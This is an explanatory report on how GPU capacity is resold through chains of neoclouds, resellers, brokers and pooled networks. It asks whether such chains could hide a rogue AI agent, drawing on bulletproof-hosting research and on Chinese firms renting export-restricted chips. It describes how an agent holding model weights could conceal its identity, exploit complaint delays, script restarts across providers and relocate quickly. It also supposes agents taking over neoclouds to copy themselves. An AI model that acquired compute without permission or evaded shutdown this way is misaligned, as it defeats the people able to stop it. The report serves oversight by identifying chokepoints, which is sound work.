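# Resold and subleased GPU capacity as a possible shelter for rogue AI agents

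## How GPU capacity is resold and who can see the user

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Large AI models need GPUs for training and for inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs. Rather than buy GPUs, many AI companies rent them from the big cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) or from neoclouds, which are newer and usually smaller firms whose main business is GPU rental. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 323 GPU cloud providers in September 2026, up from the firm's count of 124 in October 2024.

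The company that owns the chips is often not the one that bills the user. Customers sublet capacity they have reserved, and some firms rent capacity only to rent it out again. A chain of such deals can put several companies between a user and the hardware.

That distance matters for rogue AI agents, which are AI systems that act and obtain resources without the permission of any person or organisation responsible for them. If one rented GPUs through a chain of resellers, the companies able to stop it might not know it was there, or might act too late. No such case has come to light. The concern arises because criminals have long run websites on resold servers, and Chinese companies that US export rules bar from buying advanced chips have rented them through intermediaries.

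### Which agents need GPUs of their own

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program. The program sends text to the model, carries out whatever action the model's reply specifies (such as opening a web page, running a command or making a payment) and sends back the result. Only the model needs GPUs, so the program can run on a cheap rented server or a laptop.

An agent that reaches its model through a company's paid interface gains nothing from hidden GPUs, because the company runs the model on its own GPUs. The agent's weak point is its account, since the company handles every request and can close the account.

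Resale of GPU capacity matters only for an agent that has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The agent might have stolen the weights or downloaded published ones, such as those of GLM or Kimi K2.5. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, and the original developer can't shut it down. But the agent still needs GPUs, so the sellers of GPU time are best placed to stop it.

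The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes an intermediate case: startups that lease computing capacity from cloud firms and resell it without owning chips. If such a startup runs an openly published model, an agent could buy outputs from it and, if it lost the account, switch to another startup with the same model. But the agent would again be renting only an ordinary server for itself, and the startup would handle its prompts, which a company renting out whole machines does not.

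Nanos and colleagues reproduce a related warning that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave on 1 September 2026. He said the next agents to go rogue will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, which would require access to their own weights. Sutskever was thinking of a break-in and proposed better cybersecurity as the remedy. An agent that rents capacity is a different problem because it pays and looks like a customer.

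### One server, from chip maker to user

Nvidia sells the H100, a widely rented chip, to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which build it into servers and sell them to neoclouds. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the price of a server with eight H100s at about $270,000 as normally quoted, or $256,400 once the buyer removes parts that renters will not miss.

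The neocloud now needs a building with a lot of electricity. *Neoclouds*, an article in the newsletter Measured AI, describes the usual arrangement, in which a landlord, often a former bitcoin miner such as TeraWulf or Core Scientific, owns the land, the substation and the grid connection, and the neocloud holds a lease. The neocloud might then rent the server to a reseller for a year, and the reseller might rent it to a user for a week.

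Four contracts cover the machine. The neocloud has a purchase contract with the server maker, a lease with the landlord and a reservation agreement with the reseller. The user has agreed only to the reseller's terms of service. The landlord may not know about the reseller or the user. A duty to identify customers, or to shut one down on request, therefore passes from one company to the next only if each contract repeats it.

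Many real chains are shorter, and some run in an unexpected order. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies commonly sign as the customer of a neocloud and then resell the capacity to an AI lab. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because its customer has an excellent credit rating, and the big cloud company gets a share of the revenue in return. Microsoft alone was spending about $200 million a month on GPU capacity from neoclouds in 2024, according to Patel and Nishball. A middleman in the chain is therefore no sign of bad intent, since respectable companies use them for financial reasons.

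### Why capacity gets resold

GPU capacity is resold mainly because it is rented on long contracts. SemiAnalysis finds that most GPU rentals last six months or more, that large neoclouds want at least a year and prefer two or three, and that AI labs sign for four or five. But labs don't use their servers steadily. A lab that spends some weeks studying the result of a training run pays for idle servers in the meantime. The San Francisco company SF Compute began as an AI lab that had bought too large a cluster and had to sublease it or go out of business. It now makes its money from other buyers' excess capacity.

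Scarcity gives renters a further reason to over-reserve. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour, by SemiAnalysis' index. Half the providers that the firm asked for eight servers had nothing at all to offer, and it heard of renters cutting up their clusters and subletting the pieces. (SemiAnalysis arranges some of these deals itself. That gives it a good view of the market and also some interest in describing it as frantic.)

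In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that rents for the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, had fallen about 7% in a month. On 3 December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups had quietly begun renting out surplus machines. If Faisal's (2026) retelling in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* is right, one of them is a well-known company that takes in tens of millions of dollars a month.

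Both shortages and gluts lead to resale, because people reserve too much capacity when chips are scarce and resell the excess when prices fall. A renter with something to hide probably has an easier time during a glut, when sellers with idle servers and monthly bills have less reason to be selective about customers. This is a guess based on incentives, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Four forms of resale

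In a sublease, a tenant who has reserved capacity rents it to someone else. SF Compute runs an exchange for such subleases. SF Compute's *Supercomputers you can sublease* describes contracts ranging from one server for one hour to thousands of servers for several years, and tenants can sell back what they do not use. The company's resale guide gives the example of a tenant with five servers who needs only two over a three-day holiday. The tenant offers the other three through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. Buyers can take all or part of the offer, down to one server for one minute. Once a buyer pays, SF Compute removes the sold time from the tenant's account and terminates any of the tenant's machines that the remaining time does not cover.

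This kind of sublease hides little from the operator, because SF Compute runs the cluster and keeps both the buyer's and the seller's accounts. If a server can change hands by the minute, though, a complaint about abuse must give the exact time. In the private sublets that SemiAnalysis heard about, by contrast, a tenant hands out logins on its own cluster, and the neocloud may still see only one paying customer.

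Some resellers rent capacity from another provider and sell it under their own brand. One example is givemeanode, which SF Compute described in September 2026. Its purchasing software, called the treasury, calculates how many servers customers' jobs need, adds a buffer and buys the missing ones at the lowest price on the exchange. It limits each order to 24 hours of capacity and sells any surplus. All this activity appears on the exchange under one account. This hides little in givemeanode's case, because SF Compute owns the service and also operates the exchange. But SF Compute published the method, with code, for others to copy. If an outside firm did so, its supplier would see only one account, however many users were behind it.

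Renters can also see the data centre's brand on a website that a third party runs. CloudRift, a small Californian company, operates rental websites that carry the data centre's name, as its *Terms and Conditions* (2025) explain.

Brokers introduce customers to GPU providers and may never touch the hardware. Patel and Nishball compare them to estate agents and note that the end customer may not be able to see the broker's cut. Nvidia runs its own matching site. The *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* let a customer browsing the site see the technical specifications and region of the available GPUs, but not the provider's name. The provider sees the customer's name only after formally accepting a reservation request, and users must promise not to try to identify each other before then. Nvidia says it wants people to choose on technical merit.

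Nvidia's brokering arrangement gives little help to anyone trying to hide. Acceptance reveals both names before the two sides sign a contract, so a provider that wants to know its customer can find out in time to decline. Nvidia itself has little involvement in the deal. It is not a party to the contract, disclaims control over anyone's conduct, and learns who matched with whom only because the parties must report a deal once they have made one.

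Pooled networks, such as the large one run by Vast.ai, rent out machines that belong to many small owners. On its page for owners, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, Vast.ai invites anyone from a hobbyist with one server at home to a professional data centre. The owner passes an identity check, installs Vast.ai's software and sets a price. Vast.ai, which claims to have more than 120,000 renters, matches them with owners and handles the billing.

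Nanos, Nishball and Patel rented machines on Vast.ai for *Vast.ai*, a review for an earlier round of the SemiAnalysis ranking. They could see which country a machine was in but not who owned it. Their first was in Czechia, and looking up its internet address narrowed the owner down to two likely companies. This weak anonymity wouldn't help a rogue agent hide, because it conceals the owner from the renter. The owner's ignorance of the renter is more relevant. The owner can unplug the machine but doesn't need to know who is renting it, because Vast.ai has the renter's name and takes the payment (by card, or through the cryptocurrency firms Coinbase and Crypto.com).

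### What each link knows and can switch off

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what GPU sellers record, based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them. Providers routinely keep customers' names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses they log in from. They also know which hardware a customer rented and for how many hours, how much power it drew and how heavily the servers communicated with each other. They do not normally see the customer's code or data. Customers can fake much of the personal information, but they can hardly fake how many hours they rented.

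These findings date from early 2024 and concern companies that run hardware, so they are a weaker guide to a two-person reseller. For the other companies in the chain, we have to reason from what each must do to get paid. For example, a landlord that bills for electricity has to meter it but has no business reason to inspect traffic.

| Link | User's name | User's payment | Network traffic | Power use | Contents of memory | What it can switch off |
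|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or server seller | No | No | No | No | No | Future deliveries |
| Data-centre landlord | No | No | Usually no | Yes, by room or rack | No | Power to the room or rack |
| Neocloud that rents to a reseller | No, only the reseller's | No, only the reseller's | Addresses and volumes | Yes, by server | Not on bare metal; technically possible on virtual machines | Any server, or the reseller's whole account |
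| Tenant who sublets privately | Yes, as the user gave it | Yes | If it runs the gateway | Sometimes | Possible if it keeps administrator rights | The user's login |
| Reseller with its own brand | Yes, as the user gave it | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Depends on who runs the machine's software | The user's account and machines |
| Broker | Registered name | Often no | No | No | No | The account on its own site |
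| Platform of a pooled network | Yes, as the user gave it | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Possible through its software | The rental |
| Owner in a pooled network | Usually no | No | Addresses and volumes on its own line | Yes | Technically possible | The machine itself |

Whether the seller can read a user's memory depends on how it hands over the server. Neoclouds often rent out bare metal, meaning the whole physical machine with none of the provider's software running on it. Cisco, the network-equipment maker, says in a brief for neocloud customers that the provider looks after the building, power, cooling and hardware, while the customer controls the operating system, the data and the model weights. With a virtual machine, the provider's own software runs beneath the customer's and could in principle read its memory. Vast.ai's reviewers got a container, a lighter partition that shares the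 host's operating system, so an owner with administrator rights could look inside, though owners may never do so.

A provider can shut down a rented server even if it cannot see the customer's code or data. Patel and Nishball describe a separate management network in GPU clusters, in which a small controller on each server reports temperature, fan speed and power draw, and lets staff reinstall the operating system remotely. Staff don't need the renter's cooperation to do this. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, but cutting off a particular model as not currently possible without looking at the customer's code or data.

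Companies further up the chain know less about the user and have less precise ways to intervene. The reseller can close one account. The neocloud can turn off one server, if someone tells it which one. The landlord can cut power to a whole rack, which also stops other people's work. At the top, chip sellers can only refuse the next shipment. According to Stan, some have reportedly told neoclouds that they will do so if any of the capacity is to be rented to Chinese companies. The neocloud seems to matter most, because it has precise control over the hardware and can see at least some of the traffic and power use. It doesn't know the user's name, but it can turn off a server without it, and an outsider who reports an internet address and a time has usually given it enough to find the right one.

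### Three services that make up hiding

A hiding layer is an intermediary that conceals a user's identity from those who could stop the user, or slows their response. Separating the services it can provide is useful because a company may supply one and refuse the others.

Concealing identity is the easiest of these. Any reseller that pays its supplier in its own name does it, and the motive can be innocent, because a supplier with the customer list could sell to those customers directly. Companies can also add layers deliberately. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* recounts that Alibaba rented chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean shell company, according to documents reviewed by Bloomberg. Concealment keeps the neocloud from recognising a rogue agent that comes back under another reseller's account, but it does not prevent a shutdown, for the reason just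 given.

Absorbing complaints is riskier for the reseller. When a server attacks someone, the victim generally complains to whoever holds the internet address, often the neocloud or its network supplier. The neocloud forwards the complaint to the reseller and expects an answer. A reseller that stalls, or falsely reports the problem solved, gives its customer more time. But it also risks losing its own account, which would cut off every other customer it serves through that account. The service therefore makes commercial sense only if the protected customer pays well or the reseller has little else to lose.

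Moving the customer means restarting it somewhere else after a shutdown. A website is small and can run almost anywhere, but an agent needs its weights and another GPU server. Copying the weights is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in about thirteen minutes. Finding an available server is harder and depends on the market. In March 2026, an agent looking for one would have found providers sold out, as other customers did. By December, some holders of spare servers were looking for customers.

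An agent might not need an accomplice to restart after a shutdown. SF Compute advertises that customers can buy capacity with simple commands, which they can script and automate. An agent with accounts at several sellers could keep a copy of its weights in storage and restart itself, but it would first have to get those accounts. Nvidia's terms, SF Compute's resale guide and Vast.ai's page for owners contain no offer to absorb complaints or rescue a customer that another company has shut down. Criminal hosting companies sell both services, and they also started out with capacity that belonged to someone else.

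## What studies of resold servers show about sheltering abuse

Bulletproof hosting providers rent out servers, knowingly tolerate abuse, and shield customers from complaints and takedowns. The best-known early providers, such as McColo and the Russian Business Network, served criminals from their own networks, which made them easy to block. Each network that routes its own internet traffic has a public number, and when most traffic from one number was spam or malware, other networks could block all of it.

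Sellers of bulletproof hosting now rent servers from ordinary hosting companies and resell them, so anyone who blocks the whole network also blocks its innocent customers. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, the FBI and agencies in five other countries, describes such reselling as increasingly common and notes that the hosting companies may not know about it. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) reports that most of the bulletproof hosts tracked by the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus now work through layers of suppliers.

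Abuse sheltered by resold servers is the closest measured precedent for a rogue AI agent on resold GPUs. Researchers have studied it by searching public address registers and by analyzing records that police seized from a seller.

### Looking for abusive resellers from outside

A hosting company that passes a block of internet addresses to a customer or reseller can record this in Whois, the public register of address holders. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues (2017) used these entries in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* to search for abusive resellers, starting with about 30,000 addresses that appeared on a commercial blacklist over three days in July 2016. Only 50 belonged to networks with a reputation bad enough to count as bulletproof. About 80% of the blacklisted addresses were in blocks that a provider had split off from its own range, and outside customers managed 43% of those.

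The team then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on 14 features of each block, including its age, how many of its addresses were in use and how quickly websites on it came and went. In tests on blocks left out of training, the classifier caught 98% of the malicious ones, and 1.5% of its alarms were false. It probably performs worse in practice, since it flagged only a third of the blocks containing hosting that the researchers had bought from criminal sellers.

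Between December 2015 and August 2016, the study flagged about 39,000 address blocks in 3,200 networks, with more than half of the blocks in 50 networks. Almost half of the registered holders were private customers, for whom the register listed a name but no contact details.

The researchers also tried to become resellers. They invented a person with a false address, a working phone number and a newly bought website, and applied to two hosting companies, ColoCrossing and Voxility. Within days they had a server from each, for $79 and $215 a month. One company checked the phone number by text message. The other required a phone call, which was mostly a sales pitch. Many cheaper hosting companies leave abuse complaints largely to their resellers, so someone the company has barely checked may decide what happens to a complaint.

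The classifier was also slow to flag some blocks, taking 130 days on average when it did not flag them at the start. Blocks that providers handed out and later withdrew lasted 120 days on average. A reseller that changed blocks often could abandon a block before the classifier had enough evidence to flag it. The classifier flagged only 44 of about 7,000 blocks at ColoCrossing, which Alrwais and colleagues found moving blocks between its own subsidiaries and resellers.

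In three of the team's own purchases, the seller also moved the team to new addresses after the old ones appeared on a blacklist. Websites that changed address blocks passed through three flagged blocks on average and survived for 6.7 months.

All of this depends on hosting companies recording their resellers in the register. The second study found that they mostly had nothing to record.

### Inside a criminal marketplace

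In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a hosting company registered in Dominica. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues analysed its database in *Platforms in Everything* (2019). The database covered more than seven years of offers, orders, payments and rental dates. There is good reason to trust these records, because they matched data that police had intercepted by wiretapping the server for over two years before the raid.

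MaxiDed had no network or addresses of its own, and fourteen outside merchants did most of the renting. They offered servers from ordinary hosting companies on MaxiDed's site and ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse they would accept. MaxiDed found the customers, handled the payments and kept 20%. Customers saw only MaxiDed's brand and did not know the merchants existed.

The servers came from 394 hosting companies, and one merchant used 276 of those companies. Most merchants had no reseller agreement. They copied offers from hosting companies' public sales pages and, once a customer had paid, bought the server as any retail customer would. Noroozian and colleagues looked up ten servers at each of 22 reputable suppliers. The register listed someone below the hosting company in only 24% of cases, and it never listed MaxiDed. Alrwais and colleagues' search method would have missed the other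 76%, so their count of 39,000 blocks is incomplete. Because merchants can buy through ordinary accounts, a hosting company with strict rules for resellers can still supply one without knowing it.

Permission for abuse was cheap. The median physical server cost $146 a month with permission and $95 without it, and the median virtual server cost $35 with permission and $25 without it. Permission for the riskiest kinds of abuse cost more, as the table shows. The table counts each server under the riskiest activity its seller allowed.

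| What the seller allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Share cut off early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, pirated content, pornography | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Chained VPNs, servers for file-sharing downloads | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, counterfeit pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
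| Scanning the internet | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Sending traffic with a false source address, typically for attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company cut them off, so they rented for short periods when they planned something risky. Hosting companies ended 2,656 of roughly 14,300 rentals early, about 19%. The rest ran for the full paid period, and many customers then extended them.

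By a rough calculation, hosting companies were about three times as likely on any given day to cut off an attack server (serious abuse) as a file-sharing server (mild abuse). The table shows similar shares cut off for both, but the file-sharing servers were rented for 92 days and the attack servers for 31.

The reseller MaxiDed did little to prevent abuse. When a hosting company suspended one customer's server over complaints, MaxiDed asked the customer for a $300 "abuse fee" to switch it back on. It gave another customer a new IP address after the hosting company blocked the old one, and reinstalled the server when the customer admitted running a botnet controller on it. Noroozian and colleagues prefer the term "agile abuse enabler" to "bulletproof host" because MaxiDed offered customers permission and quick replacements more than protection. Real protection seems to have cost more. One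 seller quoted Alrwais and colleagues $650 a month for a physical server with protection against Spamhaus listings.

Noroozian and colleagues also looked for places where someone could have stopped the business. Two merchants supplied 89% of the offers that allowed abuse, but an outsider could hardly have identified them. Fifteen hosting companies held half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold, but if those companies had come under pressure, the merchants would probably have moved to the hundreds of other hosts. The payment firm WebMoney handled much of the revenue and could have cut it off in the early years, but by 2018 bitcoin handled almost as much.

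MaxiDed's remaining weak point was its thin profits. It took in $3.4 million over seven years and kept about $280,000 before wages and office costs, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. The profit would have been about $680,000 if the owners had paid for the servers they used for DepFile, their far more profitable file-sharing site. Only a fifth of the offers that allowed abuse ever sold, so the business was short of customers rather than servers. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small rise in costs might have made it unsustainable.

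This finding may not carry over to GPUs. A 50% markup on a $95 server barely covers the time needed to answer a complaint. GPU servers cost so much more that the same markup could make a single customer worth protecting. But a reseller that wanted to specialise in rogue agents would have very few such customers, if any, and would probably need income from other customers with something to hide.

### Delay and relocation

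Layers of resale also slow down people who report abuse. According to Arnold, the data-centre operator usually refers the investigator to a customer who keeps machines in the building, and this customer refers them to the server's owner. The owner rents out virtual machines and has only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet for the person responsible. Some suppliers have even shown police requests to the bulletproof host, according to Spamhaus. CISA adds that some hosts demand burdensome paperwork before acting on a takedown request.

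Meanwhile, according to CISA, the host can get a new network number from an internet registry in two to five business days and transfer its addresses to it, which gets around any block on the old number. If the addresses are the problem, the host can rent others from a different address broker, which Arnold calls "IP broker hopping".

Companies under threat of sanctions have moved almost as fast. In May 2025 the European Union sanctioned PQHosting, one of the two main internet providers for the host Stark Industries. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that news of the sanctions had leaked nearly two weeks earlier, and that Stark's network assets had passed to a new company by the time they were announced.

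The best recent measurement concerns a veteran host known as yalishanda, which hid customers' websites behind a changing set of servers from 19 hosting companies. Its service failed in late April 2026, around the time its operator was under house arrest in Moscow. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) tracked 2,240 website names that had been using it. By June, 801 were no longer active. Of the 1,439 active names, about 80% still ran through yalishanda's known servers, and 84 had moved to Cloudflare, a large, legitimate company that relays traffic for websites. Meanwhile, a former yalishanda reseller had set up a competing service.

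The disruption did some harm, since more than a third of the names became inactive, though some would have done so anyway. Intel 471 cannot tell whether the servers were taken over by somebody or kept running unattended. The second explanation would matter for GPUs, because a prepaid server could keep running a model after the reseller disappeared.

Customers who use standard software are harder to recognise after a move. In *Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure*, Sophos investigated ransomware attacks that came from computers with shared names. Nearly 8,000 machines on the internet had one of these names in December 2025 because hosting companies had installed them all from the same template, so a shared name did not show that a single gang was responsible. GPU servers that run the same published model with the same free software would probably look just as alike.

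Many criminals do not use a specialised host. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) covers more than a million such domains, and big cloud and content-delivery companies dominate its ranking of hosts, even though firms such as Cloudflare and Amazon accept abuse reports. The ranking probably overstates these companies' role, since a content-delivery company can relay traffic for a server that somebody else runs. Still, an abuser who can open an account with a large company may not need a hiding layer.

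### Five conditions to test on GPUs

Five conditions seem to have made resale work as a shelter in these cases. Each one can be tested on the GPU market.

1. The upstream provider does not know the end customer. This holds for GPUs if the owner of the chips can't say who is using a given server without asking the reseller. One could also repeat the experiment of Alrwais and colleagues and see whether an invented person can get an account.
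2. Many suppliers are interchangeable. The test is to count the unrelated companies that would rent out a suitable server, in the same week, to a customer whom another company has just expelled.
3. Each server is cheap enough to lose. Here one compares the prepaid rent that a shutdown wastes with the money the user has. A MaxiDed customer who paid $174 a month and lost six days was out about $35, whereas six days on eight H100s would cost about $2,700 at the spring 2026 rate.
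4. An intermediary absorbs or delays complaints. To test this, one would report the same kind of abuse on servers rented directly and on servers rented through resellers, and compare the time to shutdown. The condition holds if the reseller adds days and doesn't lose its own account.
5. Moving is quick. What counts is the time from a shutdown until the same model is running on another company's GPUs, including the time to open an account and find a free server. It has to be shorter than the time sellers need to warn each other or recognise the customer.

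The MaxiDed records suggest that some of these conditions can make up for others. MaxiDed's customers got little help with complaints, but they could manage without it because a new server was cheap and easy to find. If GPU servers are expensive and scarce, each shutdown is a bigger setback for the customer, and an intermediary that can delay it becomes more valuable. But the conditions come from businesses that survived for years. Nobody has compared those businesses with resellers that failed early, so it is hard to say which conditions were essential.

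GPU suppliers already look harder to replace, since SemiAnalysis counts 323 GPU cloud providers, fewer than the hosting companies that supplied this one criminal marketplace. Suppliers that seem independent can also depend on the same upstream company. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* identifies more than a dozen abuse-tolerant hosts that relied on a single carrier, aurologic, to connect to the wider internet. A test on GPUs should therefore count companies that share a landlord or chip owner as one supplier, at least where that landlord or owner is willing to act.

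The first condition is the easiest for hosting companies to change. CISA advises internet providers to check identity documents, company details and bank accounts, for example through a one-cent payment. It also recommends asking new customers to send a verification code, because bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and email addresses that can only receive messages. These checks would have stopped the invented reseller of 2016, or at least made the persona more expensive to create. They would be less effective against a customer who pays a real person to sign up.

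### When nobody outside has anything to report

MaxiDed's customers lost their servers early because someone complained and the hosting company acted. The outside searches also relied on traces of harm, such as blacklist entries and short-lived domain names. Spam, malware and attacks have victims who can look up the address the abuse came from.

A server that runs a model for an agent may leave no such traces. It needs no website name, and its only traffic may be an encrypted exchange with one other machine. If the agent attacks somebody, the attack will normally come from the separate server that runs its program, and the victim will complain to the company that hosts that server. An investigator would then need that server or its traffic records to discover that it had exchanged data with a GPU server.

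Criminal hosts already see the benefit of avoiding attention. Arnold describes a long-running Dutch host that police raided in 2020. It then removed most of the malware, phishing and botnet controllers from its network. It is still in business, and it now seems to limit its customers' abuse to things like pirated content, which security researchers watch less closely.

This probably makes the fourth condition less important for a rogue agent. If no complaints arrived, the agent would not need a corrupt reseller to ignore them, and an honest but incurious one would serve just as well. The agent might also keep a server much longer than MaxiDed's customers did, unless the provider itself noticed something like an odd payment or pattern of use.

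There are exceptions. An agent might run its program on the GPU server too, and then any attack would lead back to that server. If the agent paid with a stolen card, the cardholder would eventually complain. A company whose model weights had been stolen would have a strong reason to search for them, though it would need help from GPU sellers to know where to look.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no resold server shelters a rogue agent. Outside monitoring was poor even for MaxiDed, whose customers often did visible harm. Noroozian and colleagues checked 906 of MaxiDed's addresses from 2017 against five blacklists, and no list flagged more than 40. Not all 906 were abusive, but many more than 40 probably were. Such blacklists would be even worse at finding a server that only answers one agent's requests.

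## Reported cases of export-restricted buyers renting advanced chips

Journalists have traced several deals in which Chinese companies that could not buy American AI chips rented them in other countries. These are the best-documented GPU rental chains in which the user had a reason to stay hidden. Training a model on a cluster, like running an agent's model on a server, leaves no victims to complain, so anyone trying to find the user has to start from contracts, customs records or insiders willing to talk.

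### Rental, concealed rental and smuggling

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China and has refused nearly all applications, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records. These rules governed the shipment of goods, but an engineer in Shanghai can log in to a server in Jakarta without anything being shipped to China. Lawyers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal in 2024 and 2025 considered such rentals legal. The Biden administration wrote rules to close this gap, but the Trump administration scrapped them in May 2025, according to Benzinga's *Tencent Taps Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips Through Japan Cloud Deal* (2025). The United States did not restrict remote access until 16 November 2026, as Tang reports in *Trump administration moves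 to block China from indirect access* (2026). All the rentals described here began or came to light before that date.

Much of the renting was open, meaning the user signed for the chips in its own name. The Information reported that Google and Microsoft offered Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Many smaller providers did too. In concealed rentals, which were also usually legal, a shell company or business partner signed instead, and the user's name was missing from part of the rental chain.

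Smuggling takes the chips themselves into China, in breach of US law. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an appliance maker in eastern China that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia had the buyer set up a shell company there to hide the Chinese parent. That is $400,000 a server, nearly 50% above the normal price in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

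Buyers of smuggled chips keep the hardware in their own buildings, where no foreign seller can switch it off. This is a great advantage over renting, but a rogue agent would need premises, electricity and people to use the chips. Even large-scale smuggling is therefore weak evidence about what an agent could do.

*Covert Compute*, which C4ADS (2026) published in September, covers both subjects, and it is easy to take its findings on one for findings on the other. The group searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, and identified three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users:

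- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often part of much larger orders, and the sellers had no credentials from Nvidia.
- Traders diverted 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, has a web of owners who may have ties to China.

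The university purchases and the diverted shipments both concern chips that physically entered China. Only the Megaspeed pathway relates to rental, and C4ADS examined who owns the company, not who uses its servers. The $4.6 billion covers everything Megaspeed imported and is not an estimate of what went to China. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips. Its method would miss even more of the rental trade, because customs officers record a server's arrival in Malaysia but not who logs in to it afterwards.

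### Renting in one's own name

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, rented about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the Wall Street Journal's investigation of the deal. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, and by October 2025 the racks were in Indosat's data centre in Jakarta. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* wrongly says the servers arrived on "Chinese shores", which would make this a case of smuggling rather than rental.

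According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Aivres found Indosat a customer, INF Tech, and Indosat went ahead with the hardware purchase once INF Tech had signed. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, reportedly attended the negotiations.

INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers face the same regulation. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. Aivres did not respond. Its parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese firm on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled technology. INF Tech, Indosat and Fudan were not on the list, and export lawyers saw no breach of the rules.

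A much larger deal followed the same pattern. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with the Southeast Asian company Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had at the time (about $100 million). The Decoder adds that ByteDance had also been in talks about more than 7,000 B200 chips in Indonesia.

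### Renting through a go-between

Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing services, now owns GPU clusters. In July 2025 it announced that it had procured 625 servers with 5,000 B200 chips for a site in Osaka, at the request of a potential client that it described as one of the world's largest cloud providers (Datasection, 2025). A contract for a second site, in Sydney, followed in October. The Financial Times, as quoted in Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*, identified the customer as Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion. *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (MEXC, 2025), a repost that summarises the newspaper's report, lists the contracts as $406 million for Osaka and $800 million for Sydney, each over three years.

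The total rose in December, when Datasection re-signed the Sydney contract for newer B300 chips at $891 million, plus a one-off fee of $74 million for setting up a cluster reserved for this customer. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) also shows that the company's agreement with the customer runs "indirectly" through NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo company with capital of ¥10 million (about $64,000) and one shareholder who owns 90% of it. Besides acting as an intermediary, NowNaw develops software for Datasection's clusters and helps run its first Japanese site.

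Tencent told the Financial Times that its use of cloud services is "transparent and legal". Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not name the customer. Asianet Newsable reports that when Barron's asked him about Tencent, he replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no." Wolfpack Research, a short seller (a firm that profits if a company's share price falls), alleged that the chip purchases broke US export rules. Datasection denied this in its *Notice Concerning the Report Released Today by Wolfpack Research* (2025), citing advice from American and Japanese lawyers. Ishihara later said that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved the use of the chips.

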